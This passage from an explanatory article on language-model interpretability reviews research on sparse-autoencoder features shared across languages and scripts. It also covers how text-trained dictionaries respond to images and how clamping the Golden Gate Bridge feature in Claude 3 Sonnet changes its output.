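If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 60 features and share 40 of them, then 80 different features are active in total and the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. As a baseline, the team calculated the same overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations overlapped most in Haiku's middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific.

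Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs with no common alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Haiku's proportion of shared features was more than twice the smaller model's. Since each model needs its own dictionary, some of the gap could come from differences between the dictionaries.

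In a preliminary follow-up that September, Anthropic reported that the overlap rises with the length of the text. Longer texts might simply accumulate accidental matches, so the team compared single sentences from English paragraphs with their French translations. The last sentences of a paragraph tended to overlap more than the first ones, although they were not longer on average. The pattern was reversed for unrelated sentences. The team concluded that the model builds up a fuller shared representation as it processes more text. If Sonnet behaves similarly, the opening sentence of an article is a fairly hard place to test a feature, which counts slightly in favour of the Wikipedia result.

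### Grammar in 23 languages

The 2025 work closest in design to the Sonnet dictionaries is a study of grammar by Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle-layer residual stream of two open models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. The training text was mostly English, but they found that the autoencoders also reconstructed activations well on text in other languages.

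They then trained a simple classifier for each pair of language and grammatical concept, such as past tense in Turkish, to detect the concept from the model's activations. For each classifier, they picked the 32 features that most influenced its output and compared these lists between languages. Up to half of the features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that have grammatical gender.

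The classifiers depended heavily on these shared features. Removing every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages cut average performance on Llama to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them cut it to 64%, so a fairly small group of features accounted for most of the drop. The degree of sharing was similar in both models, even though over 90% of Llama's training text is English and Aya's developers balanced 23 languages.

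The researchers also changed one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a present-tense sentence into the past tense, or a singular into a plural, but for some concepts a single feature was often too weak. Sometimes the output became nonsense.

These results cover far more languages and concepts than the Wikipedia check, and they show effects as well as activation. They also show why a multilingual feature need not have one meaning. On average, 13.9% of the shared features for one grammatical value, such as past tense, were also shared features for another. The overlap between masculine gender and singular number was 40.6%, which Brinkmann and colleagues attribute to the many words that mark both at once, such as French *il*. A feature that responds to masculine singular words in 15 languages is multilingual, but it would be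 wrong to label it just "masculine".

### One language in two scripts

Serbian is unusually well suited to separating spelling from meaning, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed rule converts one into the other. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) ran 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts through models from Google's Gemma 3 family. The two versions of a sentence have no tokens in common, but the features they activated had an average overlap of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The overlap rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. In these models at least, features can respond to the same content without shared tokens.

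Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, report an apparently opposite result. They identified the neurons and dictionary features associated with particular languages in small Llama and Gemma models, then converted text in languages such as Hindi into Latin letters. The features associated with the converted text were largely different from those associated with the original, with an overlap typically below 0.3, and did not resemble the English set either.

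The two findings are compatible. Verma and colleagues looked only at features associated with particular languages, which excludes most features for a shared concept. Models also seldom encounter Hindi that software has converted to Latin letters, whereas Serbian speakers use both of their scripts. A model can have separate features for "this is Hindi in its own script" and "this is Hindi in Latin letters" and still use one feature for bridges in both scripts.

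### How often features miss a translation

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a second study by the same researcher, comes closest to the fuller test described above. It uses 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each has a paraphrase checked by native speakers and an unrelated control sentence of similar length. The main model was Gemma-3-27B. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase differ in language, script and wording, but the features they activated overlapped by 0.39 on average across the layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

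Karne also tested individual features, since overlap between whole sets of features is little evidence about any single one. The test used features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically written labels described content instead of spelling or grammar. The following table gives the share of cases in which these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. The model has 62 layers.

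| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Halfway through the model, the features failed to respond to about one in five Serbian sentences and one in eleven English paraphrases. Near the end, the failure rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for English. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

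The true gap between languages is no larger than measured, because the selection favoured English and Russian. That bias does not affect the comparison of the two Serbian scripts, where only the letters differ. Karne suggests that Cyrillic Serbian does worst because it is the rarest of the four forms in web text. A miss does not show that the model failed to understand a sentence, because the test covered only the last token and a more general feature may have been active instead.

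A Sonnet feature that responds to a concept in six languages may not respond to it in a seventh. The Wikipedia check also used sentences mainly about the bridge, where the feature is least likely to miss it. If the bridge feature resembles those in Gemma, it would probably be less reliable in languages with little web text, and its label would not indicate this.

### Features for a single language

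Some dictionary features respond to a language itself. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for these in Llama 3.2 1B with a method they call SAE-LAPE. They ran text in 15 languages through the model and recorded how often each feature was active in each language. After scaling a feature's 15 rates so that they add up to one, they calculated the entropy

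$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{15}p_k\ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the scaled rate for language $k$. A feature that is active in only one language has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active in two has ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that is equally active in all 15 has ln 15, or about 2.71.

A feature counted as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in that language, and if its rate in every other language was less than half as high. Of about two million features, 540 passed. The frequency requirement excludes any feature that is rarely active, so the others are not necessarily multilingual. A feature for a Korean landmark would fail it even if it were active only in Korean text, and so would the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

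Most of the 540 features were in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution, while those shared by nine to fifteen were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

Two further tests support the label "language-specific". Suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. The researchers also used the features to identify the language of new texts, slightly less accurately than fastText, a standard tool for the task. The label is still approximate, since one feature that qualified as Japanese was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, and a Turkish one also responded to verb endings in Romance languages.

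### Where the content and the language appear

Both kinds of feature exist, then, and their proportions change with depth. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, traced the order of events more precisely. They paired translation tasks that had the same content, one that the model does well and one that it does badly, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time, to see how the output changed.

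The control was to copy activations from a successful translation of a different sentence. If this works just as well as using the matching sentence, the copied activations must be supplying something other than the sentence's content. In Gemma-3-4B, copying at layer 16 often switched the output to English, with no measurable difference between matching and different sentences. From layer 17 onwards, activations from the matching sentence worked better. Reading-comprehension questions showed the same change between layers 16 and 17. Accuracy rose from 22% to 71% with activations from the matching question but stayed near chance with activations from another question. The choice between closely related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, became detectable only around layer 24.

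The order was the same in all three models they tested.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The boundaries were less sharp in Llama, where the switch to English built up over several layers. The experiment also changed only the last token of the prompt, so it shows when information becomes usable at that token, not where the model first computes it.

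In Gemma, Qian and Scherrer tried to produce the switch to English by changing only sparse autoencoder features. Copying the full activations put 76–97% of the outputs into English, whereas changing the selected features left the share at its normal 0–5%. This failure may be due to those dictionaries or to how the features were selected, but it means that a list of a dictionary's multilingual features may leave out part of what determines the answer's language.

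### Why a middle-layer dictionary would show sharing

Together, these studies suggest a rough division of labour between layers. Early layers combine tokens, which differ between scripts, into words and phrases. Representations in the middle layers depend more on meaning and less on language, and late layers turn the result into tokens of a particular language. The division is not strict, since the middle layers also contain language-specific features and English has some advantage there.

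However, the sharing of features across languages does not seem to depend on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and examined them with cross-layer transcoders. They found highly similar features across languages and language-specific processing in the later layers. Models trained without any English had the same shared structure.

Templeton and colleagues studied Sonnet's middle layer. If Sonnet is organised like the later models, languages share features most near that layer. A dictionary for one of the last layers might have contained more features for producing the word "bridge" in a particular language. Their evidence therefore better supports a claim about the middle layer than one about the model's features in general.

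The dictionary's limited size may also make sharing across languages look more complete than it is, because rare concepts seldom have features of their own. Suppose Sonnet had an additional direction used only for the Golden Gate Bridge in Vietnamese. Vietnamese mentions of the bridge are probably too rare for the dictionary to have learned it, so its absence from the dictionary would be weak evidence that Sonnet lacks it. The dictionary's size could hide language-specific features in this way, but it could not by itself make the shared bridge feature the most active one on a Vietnamese sentence.

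## How could a dictionary trained only on text respond to images?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to photographs of the bridge, although the dictionaries trained only on text. Photographs are further from that training data than a Korean sentence about the bridge, which is still text. Templeton and colleagues call the activations that images produce "in some sense dramatically off-distribution" for the dictionary, meaning that they differ greatly from its training data. The result encouraged the team because a safety check is most useful if it still works when a model receives unfamiliar input.

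### From a picture to the residual stream

Many open models that accept pictures have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. An adapter converts these vectors to the length the language model uses. The language model then processes them in the same layers as the vectors for text tokens. For example, in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a model that turns each picture into 256 image tokens and places them before the user's question.

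An image token's residual stream vector has the same number of dimensions as a text token's, so researchers can apply the dictionary's encoder to it unchanged. A feature learned from text will be active on an image if the model represents the pictured concept in roughly the feature's direction, and strongly enough to exceed its threshold.

Training encourages a model to use the same direction for a thing whether it appears in text or in a picture. Models learn about pictures largely by predicting text that describes them or answers questions about them. The later layers can already turn the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge into words and facts about the bridge, so if a photograph produces the same direction, the model can use those connections immediately. With a separate direction for pictures, the model would have to learn the connections again. It could still do that, particularly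 if its developers trained the language model itself on pictures and not just the adapter.

A picture can also activate features on text tokens. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, can carry information from a picture to the words of a question that follows it. A bridge feature could then be active on the word "picture" in "What is in this picture?" even if it was inactive on every image token.

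Anthropic has not published how Claude 3 Sonnet converts images into tokens, or how the company trained the model to use them. Evidence from open models points to a likely explanation for Sonnet but can't confirm it.

### When the directions match and when they don't

The invented dictionary from the worked example has features for France, moving house, formal style and computer code, each with a bias of −0.3. Suppose the model receives a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. The table gives three vectors the model might compute for one image token.

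| How the model represents the picture | Vector | Active features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the text direction for France | (1.4, 0.1, 0.1) | France 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Along a direction that no text feature has | (0.1, 0.2, −1.4) | None | 2.01 |
| Along the France direction, plus 1.0 in the last entry that all pictures share | (1.4, 0.1, 1.1) | France 1.1, formal style 0.8 | 0.19 |

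In the top row, the France feature has transferred from text to pictures. In the middle row, the model may have recognised the tower, but the dictionary cannot represent what it recognised. In the bottom row, the France feature still responds correctly, but the formal style feature is also active, as it would be on any other picture with the same shared component. Someone who saw only this photograph might think the formal style feature was responding to the Eiffel Tower itself.

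Vector length also matters. If image tokens have longer vectors than text tokens, the weighted sums grow while the biases stay the same, so more features exceed their thresholds. A dictionary trained on text can therefore fail on images by activating too many features as well as too few.

### The pictures that activated Sonnet's features

Templeton and colleagues showed example pictures for the first four features they examined: the Golden Gate Bridge, tourist attractions, transit infrastructure and brain sciences. They arranged pictures and text excerpts from low to high activation, and reported that all four features were active on relevant images.

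Claude 3 Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations per feature for specificity, all of them on text because they came from the dictionary's training data. For images, readers have only individual examples of weak and strong activation.

Two features related to computer security had more surprising responses. The feature for security vulnerabilities in code, 1M/570621, was active on pictures of people bypassing security measures. Another feature, 34M/1385669, responds in text to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It was also active on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

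A necklace with a USB drive inside looks nothing like a discussion of software, so visual resemblance can't explain the response. Both involve concealment for the sake of access or surveillance. However, the pictures are also a reason to doubt the label, because a hidden camera isn't a backdoor in code. "Secret means of access or spying" would cover both the pictures and the text. If this broader label is right, the feature could still have a single meaning, but not the one its current label describes. The pictures could also be marginal cases that the model merely associates with backdoors. To choose between these explanations, one would need to compare the feature's activation on hidden cameras with its activation on ordinary text about backdoors and on other secret objects, such as a hidden safe.

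### Removing features that respond to almost any picture

The features that were active on many pictures regardless of content correspond to formal style in the bottom row of the table above. They would rank near the top of any list of a picture's most active features, so the team used a second picture to remove them.

To find the features specific to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the team discarded every feature that was also active on an image of the singer Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining features in the 34M dictionary were:

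| Rank after filtering | Feature | What it responds to in text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 and 3 | 34M/25347244 and 34M/23363748 | Places and things in San Francisco, and San Francisco phone numbers |
| 4 | 34M/7417800 | Landmarks and nature trails |

This result is informative even with the filter. A portrait of a singer would probably not activate features for suspension bridges, the sea, fog or red paint, so features like these could have stayed on the list, but the bridge feature outranked them all. The San Francisco features are also informative, because a bridge looks nothing like a phone number, so the model must have connected the picture with something it had learned about the city.

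The team does not say where the bridge feature ranked before filtering, whereas on the six translated Wikipedia sentences it came first without any filter. The Swift picture is also a weak control for the bridge feature. A better control would be a picture of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, a red suspension bridge over water that people often mistake for the Golden Gate Bridge. If the feature responded just as strongly to Lisbon's bridge, "red suspension bridge" would describe its response to pictures better than "Golden Gate Bridge".

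Filtering with a single picture is also imprecise. It fails to remove features that are active on most pictures but happen to be inactive on this one, and it removes features that are relevant to both pictures. Venhoff and colleagues had the same problem in their open model and instead filtered by frequency, ignoring any feature active on more than 5% of their images or more than 0.5% of the text data originally used to describe the features.

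### How the team chose the pictures

Templeton and colleagues say they selected the images by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons, rather than at random. They had one tool that found the images that most activated a given feature, and another that listed the features active on a given image. Both are sensible ways to explore a dictionary, but they tend to turn up successes. For example, finding a hidden camera among the images that most activate the backdoor feature doesn't show how many other hidden cameras left it inactive.

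The study does not report what share of bridge photographs the feature missed, or what share of its responses were to something else. It also gives no separate reconstruction error for image tokens, so readers cannot tell whether the dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations as well for images as for text. One feature can respond correctly to a picture even if the dictionary misses most of what the model represents about it. The examples support the claim that some features transfer to images, but they leave open how much of Sonnet's image processing the dictionary could describe.

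Some of the responses may also be due to written words in the images. Models like Sonnet can read text in pictures, and an advertisement for a keylogger is likely to contain the word "keylogger". The backdoor feature might respond to that word much as it would in ordinary text. This would still be a form of transfer, but it would show that the model can read the word, not that it recognises the object. Photographs of landmarks can have the same problem if they include signs or captions. Templeton and colleagues do not mention any control for lettering.

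The list of features for the bridge photograph is some evidence against this explanation. Three of the five most active features for the written name are about words, but none of the four listed for the photograph is specifically about a word. If Sonnet had simply read the name in the picture, at least one word feature might have appeared near the top. It would be easy to test this directly by comparing a photograph without any lettering, a plain white image with the words "Golden Gate Bridge", and a photograph of another bridge with the wrong name printed on it.

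### How well text dictionaries fit image tokens in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot run such tests on Sonnet, but they can study open models. Venhoff and colleagues connected CLIP, an OpenAI network that turns pictures into vectors, to the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They kept both networks fixed and trained only a linear adapter between them, so that only the adapter could be responsible for any match between pictures and text features. They trained it on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. The resulting model was usable and scored about 73% on a test of whether it invents objects that aren't in a picture. An early version of LLaVA, a well-known open model, scored 69%.

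Since the language model had not changed, the team could use Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B that had trained on text. At each layer $l$, they calculated the average reconstruction error over the $N$ image tokens:

$$E_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\mathbf{v}_i^{\,l}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i^{\,l}\right\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i^{\,l}$ is the vector of image token $i$ at that layer and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i^{\,l}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction. They also measured what share of the dictionary's features was active. These two measurements used 5,000 examples and compared image tokens with text that contained the same information.

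For another 1,000 examples, they took the three most active features at each layer and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. One match was enough for the layer to pass. This criterion is fairly generous, and although the text comparison indicates how high the pass rate could go, it doesn't measure how often a description would match an unrelated picture by chance.

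Before about layer 18 of 26, the text dictionaries rebuilt image tokens poorly, with too many features active and few matching descriptions. Around that layer, error and the number of active features fell, and the descriptions started to match much more often. One would expect this pattern if the model gradually moved pictures onto directions it already used for text.

In Gemma, the middle layer would be layer 13, well before this point. Sonnet's dictionaries came from its middle layer, yet some of their features responded to relevant pictures. Anthropic may have trained Sonnet in a way that aligns pictures with text in earlier layers. Or a few strong features might transfer at a layer where the dictionary as a whole still reconstructs image tokens poorly. Measuring the reconstruction error on Sonnet's image tokens would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

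Alignment may not happen at all. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements with more models and again found late alignment in Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, image tokens had high reconstruction errors and too many active features at every layer, and the descriptions rarely matched the pictures. The model could still perform tasks with pictures, so a language model can use pictures without representing them along its text directions. A shared residual stream therefore does not guarantee the transfer found in Sonnet.

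### Training the adapter to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues then tried to produce the alignment deliberately, with a method they call VISTA. They kept the image encoder, the language model and the text dictionaries frozen, and trained the adapter with an additional term in its loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}E_l$$

Here, $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the right answer or caption, and $M$ is the set of layers where the constraint was applied. An adapter could now produce useful image tokens and still have a high loss if the text dictionaries could not reconstruct them.

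With this term, image tokens matched text tokens in both error and sparsity from the first layer onwards, in both Llama and Gemma. For Gemma-2-2B with the DINOv2 image encoder, the share of images with a matching feature description roughly tripled on average across layers. The share was similar on 500 images from DomainNet, a collection that differs substantially from the training photographs. The term slightly reduced the smallest model's overall performance but improved Llama's scores on most benchmarks.

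VISTA shows that text features are rich enough to describe much of what is in a picture. Its training rewarded a match between text features and image content, so it is less informative about how often such matches occur without that reward. The results from training without the extra term are more relevant to Sonnet.

In the same experiments, a text feature could match an object in a picture but respond most strongly somewhere else in it. Kravets and colleagues took features whose descriptions matched an object and checked whether the image token with the highest activation lay inside a box around that object. In Gemma-2-2B, it did 93% of the time with DINOv2, 70% with an encoder called I-JEPA and only 20% with CLIP. In one example with CLIP, a "cat" feature was most active on a patch that did not contain the cat. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which rewards a good summary of the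 whole picture and does little to make the network keep details in place.

### Whether the model uses the text directions in pictures

A feature could be active on image tokens without affecting the model's answer. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in LLaVA-NeXT, whose developers had trained the language model itself on pictures. They added a vector to all of the model's image tokens to try to make it describe an object of one class as another.

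Steering the model with vectors calculated from images worked. The team averaged the activations for many images in each of two classes and used the difference between the averages as the vector. When they gave the model a picture of hay bales on a farm and steered it towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting.

Vectors calculated from text performed no better than random vectors, whether they came from the weights that the model uses to output the class names or from its activations on the names as text. This suggests that LLaVA-NeXT does not use the same directions for a pictured object and its written name, at least where the intervention could change the answer. However, the experiment did not use features from a text dictionary, and a vector from a class name may represent a concept more crudely than a feature learned from millions of passages.

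Timing may explain the failure. Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. This did great damage in early layers but had a negligible effect after layer 12. They conclude that by then the model has moved the image information it needs into the text tokens. If image tokens come to resemble text only in later layers, the resemblance may appear after the model has stopped using them. However, the test measured how coherent the descriptions were, and a coherent description can be wrong, so the result is weaker evidence about when the model stops taking factual details from the image.

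Kravets and colleagues found that text directions can control what a model reports about a picture after VISTA training. In each of 100 photographs, they changed only the image tokens that covered one object. To remove the object, they subtracted the decoder vector of its text feature, and to replace it, they added the vector of another feature. A language model scored each resulting description 2 if the change worked without introducing false details, 1 if it worked but the description included other things that weren't in the picture, and 0 if it failed.

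| Adapter, with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B | Task | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Remove | 10 | 2 | 88 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary training | Replace | 3 | 0 | 97 | 0.06 |
| VISTA training | Remove | 47 | 49 | 4 | 1.43 |
| VISTA training | Replace | 59 | 28 | 13 | 1.46 |

In one example, adding "dog" to the image tokens for a picture of a cat on a couch made the model describe a dog on the couch. Subtracting "cat" made it describe a person in a white shirt and a red scarf, perhaps because it had to replace the missing cat with something.

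The failures after ordinary training agree with the result for LLaVA-NeXT. However, VISTA did not solve the problem for every image encoder. With CLIP, the mean scores were 0.40 for removal and 0.18 for replacement, both slightly lower than without the extra loss. Changing the tokens at an object's location is unlikely to work if the encoder stores information about that object elsewhere.

Templeton and colleagues describe pictures that activate Sonnet's features, but all their published steering examples use text prompts. No published result shows whether suppressing the bridge feature would stop Sonnet from recognising a photograph of the bridge. If it did, that would be much better evidence than the activations alone that the text-trained feature is part of how Sonnet processes pictures.

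### How a dictionary changes when it trains on images

Another way to judge the fit is to continue training a text dictionary on a model that accepts pictures, and see which features change. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* for three models built on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B. They continued training public text dictionaries on 50,000 pairs of pictures and questions. They trained one version on all tokens, one on image tokens only and one on text tokens only. In the last version, the text tokens came after a picture and could contain information from it.

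The version trained on text tokens had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original dictionary. Training on image tokens rotated features much more, especially in the early layers, where the adapter's output differs most from ordinary text activations. This is consistent with Venhoff and colleagues' finding of alignment in later layers. The results also suggest that images influence a model partly through text tokens, which a text dictionary fits better.

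Batra and colleagues then counted the features that had both rotated and responded during tasks with pictures. They measured rotation as the cosine between a feature's old and new decoder vectors. A feature qualified if its cosine was among the lowest 25% and it was active at all on the picture data. About 5% of features qualified in the Llama-based model, 20% in the Gemma-based one and 13% in the Qwen-based one.

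These shares depend on the cutoff. Only a quarter of the features could pass the rotation test, so none of the three shares could have exceeded 25%. The shares do not measure what proportion of features changed their meaning. Features that are active during a task with pictures may also be responding to the question rather than the picture. The researchers checked this by changing the picture and keeping the text the same, which reduced the selected features' average activation in every area they tested.

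The team also tested whether features were responding to words in the question. Some features were more active on questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another. When the team replaced these questions with neutral ones, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged, about 60% of the candidate features were still active. The rest may have depended on words in the question. This control does not address words inside the picture, but it shows how many apparently visual features can fail a check for a textual explanation.

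The surviving features also affected behaviour. When the researchers removed individual features for spatial relations from the text tokens, accuracy on the questions most relevant to each feature fell by 6–31%. Accuracy on general questions about pictures changed by no more than 1.5%. This dictionary had already been adapted to pictures, so the result does not apply directly to a dictionary like Sonnet's, which had not.

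Rajaram and colleagues trained dictionaries on a mixture of text and image tokens from LLaVA-NeXT. Human raters separately described what each feature responded to in text and in pictures, then judged whether the descriptions matched. The share of matching features was higher in deeper layers, but the team describes representations of text and pictures as "quite disjoint" overall. Because these dictionaries were trained on both kinds of data, a lack of training images cannot explain a failure to find shared features.

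A study of LLaVA 1.5 seems to support sharing more strongly, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on the model's middle layer while it captioned images. They asked the model to define a concept, such as a clock, without a picture, then showed it a picture of the same thing and asked for a description without naming it. For nearly all the classes they examined, the two tasks shared many of their most active features.

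The researchers took the features for the picture from the model's written response, not from the image tokens. A definition of a clock and a description of a clock are both text about clocks, so they should activate similar features even if the model represents the picture differently. The experiment shows that the picture led to text about the right concept. Olson and colleagues present the overlap in features as a qualitative observation that needs further testing.

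### Eyes in faces made of text

Researchers can study depictions without an image encoder or an adapter by using pictures made of text. In October 2025, Anthropic published preliminary experiments with two such formats. ASCII art arranges ordinary characters into a picture, for example by using two @ signs as the eyes of a face. SVG is a language for drawing with code, in which a face might be a large circle with two smaller ones inside it. The team removed all comments and descriptions that could have revealed what the drawings showed.

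A feature from a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on the eyes in both formats and on prose about eyes in several languages. An @ sign, a line of code for a small circle and the word "eye" share no spelling, so the feature cannot depend on particular tokens. The team found similar features for other parts of faces and for animals in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Context determined whether the eyes feature responded. An @ sign alone did not activate it, but a single underscore, two slashes for the forehead and two @ signs were enough. When the team moved the SVG code for the eyes above the code for the face, the feature became inactive, even though the code would still draw circles in the same positions. The model now processed the eyes before any code that indicated they were part of a face.

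Order also mattered in a drawing by a person. The code for a dog's nose originally came before the code for its eyes and did not activate any nose feature. When the team moved it after the code for the eyes, a nose feature responded. Details such as colour had a less consistent effect. The team lists the colour of the circles among the clues that affected the eyes feature in the simple face, but found that colour made little difference in the more complex dog drawing.

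Steering worked in some of these drawings too. The team gave Sonnet 4.5's base model the code for a smiling face and asked for another in a similar style. Suppressing a feature that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown, and strengthening one that promotes "cat" added ears and whiskers. The team had found these features using plain sentences. They worked better for steering than features that only respond to smiles or cats in the input, so a feature that recognises something in a drawing may not help the model draw it.

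These experiments show that a feature can respond to a depiction because of what the model has inferred from its surroundings. When the team moved the curves of the dog's mouth away from its eyes, a feature for mouths and lips became most active on the dog's red collar. A rounded red shape near a pair of eyes could easily be a mouth, and the feature seems to have followed the model's mistaken interpretation of the drawing. The experiments used later models and only text inputs, so they cannot show that Sonnet's bridge feature transferred to photographs in the same way.

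## What happened when the Golden Gate Bridge feature was turned up?

To find out how the bridge feature affects what Sonnet writes, Templeton and colleagues clamped it, meaning they fixed its activation at a value they chose while the model was running. Clamping is a form of steering, the general term for changing a model's output by altering its activations. When they clamped the feature high enough, Sonnet claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

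### How clamping works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model as usual up to the middle layer, and take the residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ for a token.
2. Pass the vector through the dictionary to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the error $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. In the reconstruction, replace one feature's activation with a chosen value $c$, and leave all the other features as they were.
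4. Add the error back, unchanged.
5. Put the new vector in place of the old one and run the remaining layers.

The team did this at every token, in the user's message as well as in Sonnet's reply.

The reconstruction is incomplete, so the team kept the error, which is the part it misses. If they had passed on only the reconstruction, Sonnet would have lost that part at every token, and any change in its answers might have come from the loss rather than from the feature.

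Keeping the error also makes the arithmetic simple. Let $a$ be the feature's current activation and $\mathbf{u}$ its decoder vector, scaled to a length of one. The reconstruction contains $a\mathbf{u}$, and the clamp replaces this with $c\,\mathbf{u}$, so the new vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \big(\hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c-a)\,\mathbf{u}\big) + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c-a)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Clamping a feature therefore adds a multiple of its direction to the original vector, and that multiple is the chosen value minus the current one. In the invented dictionary from the first worked example, the token "Lyon" had the vector (1.5, 1.0, 0.2) and a France activation of 1.2. Clamping France to 5 changes the reconstruction from (1.2, 0.7, 0) to (5, 0.7, 0). Adding back the error of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) gives (5.3, 1.0, 0.2), which is the original vector plus 3.8 in the France direction.

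The bridge feature is inactive on most text, so its activation $a$ is zero and nearly every token receives the same addition. Tokens that mention the bridge receive slightly less. The chosen value can also be negative, which pushes the vector away from the feature's direction, even though the encoder never produces negative activations.

The layers before the middle don't receive the added vector. They process only the text, but that text soon includes what the steered model has written about bridges.

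### How large the change is

The team states each clamp as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the dictionary's training data. We can judge the size of the change by comparing the added vector with a typical activation vector. After the team's normalisation, a typical vector is about $\sqrt{D}$ long, where $D$ is the dimension of the residual stream.

Sonnet's $D$ is not public, so these numbers are invented. Suppose $D$ is 10,000, which gives a typical length of 100, and the feature's highest observed activation is 15. Suppose also that the feature is inactive on the token and its direction is perpendicular to the original vector.

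| Clamp, as a multiple of the maximum | Length of added vector | Length of new vector | Share of squared length due to the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 101 | 2% |
| 5 | 75 | 125 | 36% |
| 10 | 150 | 180 | 69% |
| 100 | 1,500 | 1,503 | 99.6% |

At its normal maximum, the feature contributes a small part of the vector, as one might expect when up to 300 features are active at once. At ten times that maximum, the added vector is longer than the entire original vector. In Sonnet, the ratio of the two lengths could be larger or smaller, depending on the feature's true maximum.

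Most transformers rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer uses it. If Sonnet does this too, a large addition also weakens everything else in the vector. In the example, the token's original content would reach the next layer at about 55% of its usual strength with a clamp of 10, and at about 7% with a clamp of 100. With the clamp of 100, later layers would receive almost the same input at every token.

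Clamping a feature to around 100 times its maximum observed value, in either direction, typically made Sonnet produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Values within the observed range were usually too weak to have an interesting effect. The team mostly worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the strength needed varied by feature. Twice the maximum was enough for the inner-conflict feature and three times for the code-error feature, while the scam-email and Golden Gate Bridge features needed ten times.

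Templeton and colleagues suspect that such high values are necessary because they changed only one feature at a time. In ordinary text, a feature is usually active together with several related ones. For example, at least five features for the landmark and its name were active on the word "Bridge" in "Golden Gate Bridge". A clamp raises one of these and leaves the others at zero, so that one may need a higher value to make up for the rest.

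Another, simpler reason may be that the observed range comes from activations on normal text, and reading about the bridge doesn't normally make Sonnet claim to be the bridge. To change the answer to an unrelated question, the clamp also has to affect the answer more than the question does. The team did not test either explanation, for instance by raising all five features together to see whether a lower value would be enough.

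### Two published examples

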